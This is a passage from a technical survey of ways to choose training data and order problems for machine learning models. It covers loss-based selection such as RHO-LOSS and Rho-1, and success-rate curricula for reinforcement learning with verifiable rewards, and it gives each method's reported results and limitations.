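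Reducible holdout loss selection (RHO-LOSS) adds a second measurement. Its aim is to choose the example that would most improve predictions on a holdout set, meaning data kept out of training. Training on every candidate to find out would cost too much, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. The improvement in the log probability of the holdout labels from learning an example (x, y) is

log p(y | x, training data and holdout) − log p(y | x, training data)

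An example therefore helps to predict the holdout set exactly as much as the holdout set helps to predict the example. In terms of losses, the score is

score = loss of the current model − loss of a model that has also seen the holdout set

Mindermann and colleagues simplified the second term by training a small reference model on the holdout set alone, once, before the main training began. The following losses are made up to show how the score works:

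| Example | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mislabelled | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Outlier | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

High-loss selection would choose the mislabelled example, while RHO-LOSS chooses the last one. The holdout set doesn't help predict a random label, so the reference model's loss on the mislabelled example stays high, and subtracting it removes most of the current model's loss.

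RHO-LOSS's simplifications change the ranking of examples considerably. On a test with handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the simplified scores and a much more exact version was 0.51. The method still worked with weak reference models. On Clothing-1M, a collection of a million web photographs with many wrong labels, the reference model was only 62% accurate, but RHO-LOSS matched the best accuracy of random selection in 18 times fewer training steps, averaged over several types of network.

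That figure leaves out the computation used to choose examples. Scoring ten candidates to keep one takes about 3.3 times as much computation as training on that one. When Mindermann and colleagues counted all the computation, including the reference model's, RHO-LOSS needed 2.7 times less than random selection on Clothing-1M. Developers with spare machines can score candidates in parallel, so the saving in time may be larger.

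### Errors that reveal a shortcut

The case for concentrating on errors is much stronger when examples are hard because the model has learned the wrong rule. Suppose 95 of 100 photographs of waterbirds show water in the background and the other five show land. A classifier can get 95% of them right by looking only at the background. The five it gets wrong are the ones that could teach it to look at the bird.

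*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples counted many times over. If each of the five photographs counts 20 times, they outweigh the other 95, and the background no longer predicts the label. The first model's training has to stop early, because a network trained for long enough memorises the exceptions and has no errors left to collect.

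On a standard test with waterbirds and landbirds, accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, rose from about 73% with ordinary training to about 87%. Average accuracy fell from about 97% to 93%, so the model would be slightly less accurate for users whose photographs follow the usual pattern.

*Learning from Failure*, by Nam and colleagues (2020), trains two networks side by side. The loss of the first favours examples that it already finds easy, which makes it rely even more on the shortcut. The second network weights each example by

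weight = loss of the first / (loss of the first + loss of the second)

A waterbird on land with losses of 3.0 and 1.0 would get a weight of 0.75, while a waterbird on water with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 would get 0.09. The first network resembles a negative teacher, but it only identifies which examples the shortcut gets wrong.

Both methods assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real rule and that most early errors come from it. Mislabelled photographs also end up among the errors and get the same extra weight. *Just Train Twice* partly guards against this by tuning the amount of extra weight and the stopping point on a small validation set with human-labelled groups. The developer therefore has to know in advance which shortcut to look for.

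### Searching for new failures

Where a program can generate problems and check the answers, a developer can look for failures outside the training set and rule out wrong labels altogether. Vejendla (2025), in *Teaching by Failure*, does this with counterexample-driven curricula, in five rounds:

1. A script generates 50,000 new problems, with longer ones in later rounds.
2. The current model answers them, and a program marks the answers.
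3. The method keeps the problems that the model got wrong, with the right answers attached, and drops any that nearly duplicate a problem already in the training set.
4. The model trains further on the old data and the new failures together.

One wrong answer is enough to select a problem, whereas many reinforcement learning methods estimate a success rate from several attempts.

Vejendla trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks such as adding numbers of up to three digits, and then tested them on longer inputs. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against length, so 1 would mean perfect accuracy at every length tested:

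| Training | Addition | Sorting | News topics | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original short examples only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Plus random new examples | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Self-paced learning | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ALiBi, a network design for long inputs | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Counterexamples | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The headline claim of up to 30 times better extrapolation comes from comparing 0.61 with a near-zero baseline of 0.02, from a model that had trained on nothing longer than three digits. Training on random new examples is a fairer comparison, and training on counterexamples still scored far higher. It was also faster on sorting, where the model reached a score of 0.25 in about 5.6 hours with counterexamples, compared with 16.5 hours with random examples.

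In the first round of training, 65% of the addition failures came from carrying a single digit. By the fourth round, 5% did, so the curriculum had shifted to other kinds of errors without anyone defining what counts as difficult.

On the text tasks, where no program can generate and check new problems, the method only reselected long examples from the existing data whose right label the model had given a low probability. The ALiBi design, which trained only on the original examples, beat it on all three tasks. Vejendla did not test large models or harder tasks such as mathematical word problems. The main danger of concentrating on errors is that some examples are mislabelled or unlearnable. An arithmetic script can't produce such examples, but few real datasets come with a script like that.

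### Choosing text for language models

The first careful comparison of selection methods for language models was discouraging. These models seem well suited to selection because they learn mostly from web text, which is noisy and far more plentiful than a developer can use. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an early language model, for a fixed amount of computing time. After 12 hours, the scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, were 77.8 with random selection, 76.6 with a rule that favours high losses, and 76.5 with RHO-LOSS. After 24 hours the gaps were half a point or less.

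They then ignored the time spent selecting examples and let every method train for the same number of steps. RHO-LOSS took 5.3 times as long and scored 77.2, while the high-loss rule scored 77.9 and random selection 77.8. Some earlier speedups had come from comparing a finished run with an ordinary run still in progress. Models tend to improve sharply at the end, when the step size shrinks to zero, so an ordinary run measured halfway looks worse than one planned to end at that point.

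One possible reason for the weak results is that a passage of text mixes easy, learnable and unpredictable words, and its average loss hides the differences. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the RHO-LOSS idea to single tokens in *Rho-1*. They tracked the loss on about 320,000 tokens while a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical web pages. The model already predicted 51% of the tokens well. The loss stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. It fell notably on only 26%, the tokens that were both unlearned and learnable.

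Their method trains a reference model on a small, high-quality set of mathematical text, then scores each token by its excess loss, the current model's loss minus the reference model's. The model reads every token but trains only on the top 60% or 70%. Average accuracy on nine mathematics tests, in percent, was:

| Model | Before | All tokens | Selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 13.4 | 21.6 | 38.1 |
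| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 52.0 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

The gains are large, but the reference data included mathematical text written by GPT models, and the comparison run had no access to it. The method may have favoured tokens that look like worked solutions as much as tokens the model had yet to learn. The advantage also shrank to 6.2 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the same worked solutions and let them run code.

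Selection by excess loss looks weaker in fine-tuning, where the data are usually clean already. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics and tested it on the MATH competition problems. The model scored 16.7% after training on all tokens, 14.7% with Rho-1's selection and 11.3% with a random selection. However, training on all tokens damaged the model's other abilities, lowering its average score on four general tests from 45.5% to 40.8%. The average was 44.9% with Rho-1's selection and 45.3% with the random one, so training on fewer tokens was apparently enough to protect those abilities, whichever tokens were chosen.

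Data selection helps more when the fine-tuning data are noisy. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) corrupted the solutions to a set of grade-school math problems. Reweighting the examples by their estimated effect on a holdout set gave results comparable to training on the clean originals.

Recent methods for initial training have mostly moved from measuring the model's error on a text to estimating whether learning the text would reduce the loss on a chosen target set. They compare the parameter change that the text would cause with the change that would most help the target, for example by taking the dot product of the two. In a model with two parameters, the most helpful change might be (1, 0). A text that the model predicts badly might cause a change of (0, 5) and score 0, while an easier text that causes a change of (1, 1) would score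 1.

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, reported an average gain of 2.2% over random selection on ten benchmarks, for 4.7% more computation. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, reran OPUS on a 124-million-parameter model and found that it did worse than random selection for about the same computing time. Random selection finished training in 28.8 GPU-hours with a loss of 3.519 on the target tasks. In about that time, OPUS reached a loss of 3.625, and it would have needed 209 GPU-hours to finish. Text length may explain the difference. OPUS scores each candidate by its first 512 tokens, which adds relatively little computation when training on sequences of 6,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Wang and colleagues did, but much more when the candidates are ordinary web pages.

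Fan and Jaggi's own method avoids most of the cost. Ordinary training already produces the numbers needed to score the texts it uses, so a simple linear model learns from those scores to predict the value of new texts. The language model never has to read the texts that the method rejects, and the total overhead is about 5.6% of the computation. With the 124-million-parameter model, average accuracy on eight benchmarks, in percent, was 43.2 with random selection. With selection it depended on the target and on how strictly the method chose:

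| Method and target | Keeps 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to benchmark questions | 45.1 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| DAiSy, benchmark questions | 45.2 | 46.9 | 48.5 |
| DAiSy, high-quality educational web pages | 45.0 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| DAiSy, ordinary web pages | 43.6 | 42.7 | 43.1 |

The method in the first row picks texts that resemble the target, using no information about the model. It accounted for nearly all of the gain when selection was mild. When selection was strict, using the model's current state added about two points. Selection gained nothing when the target was ordinary web pages, so most of the benefit came from steering the model towards particular material rather than from finding its weaknesses. Strict selection also made the models worse at predicting general web text.

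The advantage shrank further when data were scarce. Fan and Jaggi limited the training data to 10 billion tokens, so that random selection would repeat each text about 3.4 times. Versions of the selector that relied heavily on the model's past preferences repeatedly chose the same narrow set of texts, and the model began to overfit after about 20 billion tokens of training.

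## How hard should the next problem be?

In supervised training, a model can learn even from an example it always gets wrong, because the example includes the right answer. In RLVR, the model learns only from whether its own attempts are correct, so what it can learn from a problem depends on its success rate p on that problem.

### Why both extremes waste effort

GRPO makes no update when a group's attempts all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

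1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

where p^8 is the chance that every attempt succeeds and (1 − p)^8 the chance that every attempt fails. This comes to 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.05 and 8% at p = 0.01. Success rates of 0.95 and 0.99 give the same 34% and 8%. For the coat problem, with p = 0.375, it is 98%.

The curve is nearly flat in the middle. At p = 0.25 or 0.75, nine groups in ten are still mixed, so a developer doesn't need to aim for exactly 0.5. Larger groups recover some of the hard problems. At p = 0.01, a group of 64 attempts is mixed 47% of the time, about six times as often as a group of eight, but uses eight times as many attempts.

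Mu and colleagues had a model make eight attempts at each problem in two widely used training sets. The model got some attempts right and others wrong on 46.9% of the problems in DeepScaleR-40K and 27.1% of those in OpenThought-114K. These shares depend on the model as well as the data, and more problems become too easy as training goes on.

A model can still learn to be brief from problems it always solves. Mu and colleagues added a small bonus for right answers shorter than the group's average and a penalty for longer ones. On four mathematics tests, the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank from 6,057 tokens to 4,492, with little loss of accuracy.

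### The learnability score

The reward for one attempt is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

This quantity, called learnability, is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.048 at p = 0.05 and 0.01 at p = 0.01. It is also half the chance that, of two attempts at the problem, one succeeds and the other fails.

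*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) connects this score to the speed of learning. A small training step raises the average reward by roughly the step size times the squared length of the policy gradient. If the advantage is the reward minus p, that squared length can't exceed p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the model. Because this is only an upper limit, a model may still learn nothing from a problem with a high score. One of the paper's examples is the question "I just flipped a coin. Is it head or tails?", where the success rate stays at 0.5 however long the model trains.

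The limit also doesn't apply to standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor p(1 − p). For GRPO, the chance of a mixed group matters more.

LILO draws four times as many problems as a training step needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest learnability. In the table, PPO and VinePPO are other policy-gradient methods, GSM8K is a set of grade-school problems, and ORZ57K is a larger mixed collection.

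| Method | Training problems | Final accuracy without LILO (%) | With LILO (%) | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1 | 21.8 | 2.5 times |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1 | 53.2 | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8 | 24.9 | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2 | 55.9 | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5 | 37.1 | 1.5 times |

The last column gives the reduction in steps needed to match the ordinary run's best score. It doesn't count the attempts that LILO generates and discards. The GRPO run took 1.5 times fewer steps but generated four times as many attempts per step, so it needed about 2.7 times as many attempts to reach the same accuracy. Foster and colleagues argue that generating text is easy to spread over many machines. In their timings, LILO lengthened a PPO step from 220 seconds to 280. It added only 50 seconds to VinePPO's 2,000-second step, because VinePPO already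 generates so many attempts.

On GSM8K, the model's accuracy on the training problems approached 95%, and LILO had to search a pool eight times the batch size to find enough problems of middling difficulty. Accuracy on the test problems stayed below 60%, and LILO did not narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. It also barely improved a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, although plenty of problems with high learnability remained. *VCRL* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also chooses problems by the variance of a group's rewards and reports gains on five mathematics benchmarks.

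### The 85% rule

By contrast, Wilson and colleagues calculated in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for Optimal Learning* (2019) that a learner improves fastest when it gets about 85% of its exercises right.

Their learner sorts items into two classes. Each item lies at a distance Δ from the boundary between the classes, so a large Δ makes it easy, and random noise blurs the learner's reading of it. If the noise follows a bell curve and β is the learner's precision, the error rate is Φ(−βΔ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Gradient descent then raises the precision at a rate proportional to

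Δ × φ(βΔ)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For very easy items φ is almost zero, and for very hard ones Δ is. The product is largest when βΔ = 1, which gives an error rate of Φ(−1), or 15.9%.

The figure depends on these conditions. With other noise distributions, the same calculation gives a best accuracy of 82% or 75%. With only two classes, guessing is right half the time, while a guess at an open-ended mathematics problem is almost never right. The learner also improves by gradient descent on its error rate, not by comparing its own attempts. At p = 0.85, a GRPO group of eight contains both correct and incorrect attempts only 73% of the time, and learnability is about half its maximum. The rule is therefore a poor guide to RLVR, although a developer may have other reasons to prefer problems that the model mostly solves.

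In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of programs that generate and check puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever its performance passed 70% over 20 training steps. It learned faster and finished with a higher reward than a model trained on all lengths from the start. This kind of schedule needs a reliable measure of difficulty, such as word length, and most collections of problems don't have one.

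### Replay, learning progress and bandits

Prioritized level replay, which Minqi Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced in 2021 for agents in computer-generated games, does not need such a measure. It stores the levels the agent has played, scores each by how much the agent still seems able to learn from it, and replays high-scoring levels more often. It also raises the priority of levels the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores may be out of date.

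Older curricula used simpler rules. One, from Florensa and colleagues' work on robot goals, keeps tasks with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9. Another favours tasks with high absolute learning progress, meaning those whose success rate is rising or falling quickly. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses both as baselines. The coin question scores zero on learning progress because its success rate never changes. But learning progress is hard to measure. With eight attempts at p = 0.5, the success rate has a standard error of 0.18, so the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of 0.25.

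Other methods treat the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must work out which slot machines pay best while playing them. SEC (2025) tracks the average size of the GRPO advantages that each kind of problem has recently produced, and samples kinds with larger averages more often. *Actor-Curator* (2026) trains a second model, the curator, to assign each problem a probability of being chosen. After each update, the curator's reward for a problem is an estimate of how much training on it improved performance on the whole target set. This reward should also make the curator less likely to choose problems like the coin question.

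Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, compared several of these methods on puzzles that a program generates. A "level" is a setting of the generator, such as four dice with ten faces each. Their own method scores a problem by its regret, which is zero if no attempt succeeds and otherwise 1 minus the success rate. A problem solved once in eight attempts scores 0.875, the coat problem scores 0.625, and a problem solved seven times scores 0.125, so the method gives priority to the hardest problems that the model can solve at all. It also creates new levels by slightly changing the settings of promising ones, and tries some levels at random.

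Accuracy in percent after 500 steps, averaged over four runs, was:

| Method | Dice probabilities, Qwen3-4B-Base | Largest island in a grid, Olmo3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed levels, chosen uniformly | 31.9 | 45.3 |
| Fixed levels, prioritized replay | 31.2 | 52.0 |
| Fixed levels, SEC | 33.3 | 48.3 |
| Frontier learning | 71.8 | 73.7 |

On the dice task, choosing cleverly among fixed levels did almost no better than choosing at random. Faro and colleagues tried six learning rates for uniform sampling and SEC, and neither method rose above about 35%. On the island task, prioritized replay beat uniform sampling by 6.7 points, but individual runs varied by about as much.

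Most of frontier learning's advantage came from new levels. Priority and random exploration without mutation scored 33.5% on the dice task. Mutation with uniform selection scored 47.1%, and mutation guided by regret scored 62.5%. Selection by regret helped considerably, but only when mutation supplied new levels. The test included levels harder than those in the fixed set, which favours any method that can reach them. Frontier learning also needs a generator with adjustable settings.

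### Estimating difficulty without extra attempts

A selector needs an estimate of the success rate before the model makes its training attempts. LILO gets the estimate by making extra attempts, while other methods use the results of past attempts, which go out of date. With 150,000 problems and 256 per step, a problem comes up about once in 590 steps. In *FADE*, Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026) found that old success rates stopped predicting current ones after about 100 steps, but that the ranking of problems by difficulty lasted for hundreds of steps.

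FADE therefore estimates the two separately:

log [p / (1 − p)] = z · θ − b

Here z lists how much the problem draws on each of 32 skills, inferred from its text. The vector θ gives the model's current ability in each skill, and b is the problem's difficulty. Every batch of attempts updates θ, which changes the estimated success rate for all problems that use those skills. Suppose a problem uses one skill, with z = 1 and b = 0.5. If the model's ability rises from 0 to 1, the estimated success rate rises from 0.38 to 0.62, even if the model has not tried that problem again.

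Duncun and colleagues put FADE into existing selection methods and gave every method the same total number of attempts, including any used to measure difficulty. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in percent, was:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, own estimates | With FADE | Llama-3.2-1B, own estimates | With FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, uniform selection | 37.0 | – | 12.9 | – |
| PCL, which trains a model to predict success | 35.0 | 37.9 | 13.4 | 14.7 |
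| GRESO, which uses past rewards | 39.1 | 41.2 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| GVM, which makes trial attempts first | 42.7 | 45.5 | 12.3 | 14.1 |

Two of the six combinations that used their own estimates did worse than no selection. PCL's predictions became inaccurate as the model changed. GVM, which gives each problem a number of attempts proportional to √(p(1 − p)), used much of its budget on trial attempts that the weaker Llama model mostly failed. In one comparison, measuring every success rate with eight fresh attempts took 42.8 compute hours, while FADE took 0.06. FADE relies on a problem's text to show which skills it needs, so it would help less with short puzzles whose wording doesn't reveal the hard algorithm they require.

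### What a curriculum provably saves

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, proved that a model can save a great deal by using its own results to choose problems, a process they call autocurriculum. Their algorithm adapts boosting:

1. It trains a first model until it solves about three-quarters of the problems.
2. A verifier checks the models trained so far on further problems.
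3. The algorithm picks problems with a weight equal to the chance that one more correct model would decide the final vote. These are mostly problems that earlier models got wrong.
4. It trains another model on them, and repeats.
5. The final answer to any problem is the most common answer among the models.

Let ε be the target error rate and d a measure of how complex the models are. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, ordinary fine-tuning needs d/ε worked solutions from a teacher, while the curriculum needs only d. If d is 1,000 and ε is 1%, ordinary fine-tuning needs 100,000 solutions and the curriculum needs 1,000. The curriculum still needs d/ε problems, but for most of them it needs only the verifier's verdict.

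The algorithm in the second result has no teacher. It starts from a reference model that writes the correct solution to any problem with a probability of at least 1/C. The number of attempts it generates falls from d × C/ε to d × C + d/ε. With the same d and ε and a C of 100, that is 200,000 attempts instead of 10 million. The number falls because the algorithm searches for a correct solution, which takes about C attempts, only on the few problems it selects.

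The theorems make no assumption about how difficult the problems are, but they do assume that the verifier never makes a mistake, that each problem has one correct answer, and that some model of the given kind solves every problem. The main results cover models that always give the same output for a given problem. For models that write at random, as language models do, the teacher result guarantees only a 60% chance of a right answer on all but a fraction ε of the problems. The algorithm also produces a vote among several models, whereas GRPO updates one model continuously. The theory doesn't cover problems that the reference model can't solve, which the algorithm gives up on.

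The perfect verifier is especially important because boosting performs poorly when labels are wrong. The theorems therefore support practising on current failures when the answers are reliable, but they do not show that a success rate of 0.5 is best.

### Problems the model never solves

The simplest way to handle groups whose attempts all agree is to drop them. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, does this and generates more groups until the batch is full. The extra attempts can use more compute than they are worth. When Faro and colleagues gave DAPO the same total number of attempts as the other methods on the dice task, it scored 25.4%, compared with 31.9% for uniform selection.

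Waiting for a model to improve helps only a little with problems it can't solve. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition problems. After 1,200 steps of GRPO, it still failed all eight attempts at more than three-quarters of them. Some of the 147 were probably very hard for the model rather than impossible, since a problem with a 1% success rate has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

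Hints make such problems usable. Zhu and Han had a stronger model write step-by-step solutions and showed the student some of the first steps. The share of the 147 problems solved within eight attempts rose from 2.2% with no hint to 34.0% with a quarter of the steps and 85.4% with all of them. Their curriculum sets a maximum number of steps for each problem, draws a random number up to that maximum at each visit, and lowers the maximum to the number drawn if at least half the attempts succeed. The maximum never rises, so the student practises more and more without help.

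The student trained this way on 128 of the problems averaged 47.3% on nine tests, compared with 44.3% for GRPO on all 2,000 problems and 36.8% before training. On 90 AIME problems, Pass@256 was 57.8% before training, 60.0% with GRPO and 70.0% with the hints. The comparison gives the hints an advantage, because GRPO had no access to the stronger model. Finding the unsolved problems also took 128,000 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a teacher's help on a few problems just beyond the model's limit, and also reports more consistent gains at Pass@256 than with ordinary RLVR.

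Zhu and Han's student did less well when they fine-tuned it on complete solutions to the same 128 problems, averaging 39.8%. Mu and colleagues put a stronger model's correct solutions into GRPO groups in which most attempts had failed, using 2,560 problems and up to four solutions for each. This did no better on the 2024 AIME than continuing ordinary training, and neither did a loss designed for such borrowed solutions. Mu and colleagues suggest that the problems were beyond the model's capacity, or that reinforcement learning only strengthens reasoning the model can already produce. Zhu and Han's results count against the second explanation, although their student had no earlier reinforcement learning and Mu and colleagues' student had a lot.

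A developer can also replace an unsolvable problem with related ones. SwS, a 2025 method by Liang and colleagues, records which problems a model keeps failing during training, identifies the concepts they involve, and has a language model write new problems around those concepts. If a model kept answering 80 to the coat problem, a suitable new problem might be to find the price of a $200 bicycle after a 10% increase and then a 10% decrease, which is $198. CLPO has the model itself rewrite hard problems in a simpler form with the same answer. In both methods, a new problem may come with a wrong answer.

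### Forgotten skills and wrong answer keys

A selector that drops solved problems stops measuring whether the model can still solve them. Absolute learning progress guards against this because a falling success rate also raises a task's priority, and the second term in prioritized replay forces occasional checks. In Faro and colleagues' 200-step runs, removing that term lowered accuracy only from 39.2% to 38.8%, but a model has more time to forget in longer training. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) attributes part of the apparent benefit of easy-to-hard training to recency, since the hard problems come last. It concludes that a good order can't make up for kinds of problem missing from the training data, and treats replaying earlier problems as a way to retain skills.

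Foster and colleagues found that storing a set of promising problems and refreshing it only occasionally led to massive overfitting, so LILO makes a new selection at every step.

The success rate also doesn't show whether the reference answer is wrong. If the answer key for the coat problem wrongly listed 80, the success rate would still be 0.375, so a selector would give the problem the same priority. If the model later learned the right method from other problems, its success rate on this one would fall towards zero, and the problem would look very hard. Methods that favour the lowest success rates above zero are especially likely to select such problems, because an occasional "success" may be a mistake that matches the wrong key.

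Asking a stronger model is a partial check for wrong reference answers. Zhu and Han dropped 11 of their 147 unsolved problems because the teacher's answer also failed to match the reference. This probably removed some problems with wrong reference answers, along with some that were too hard for the teacher.
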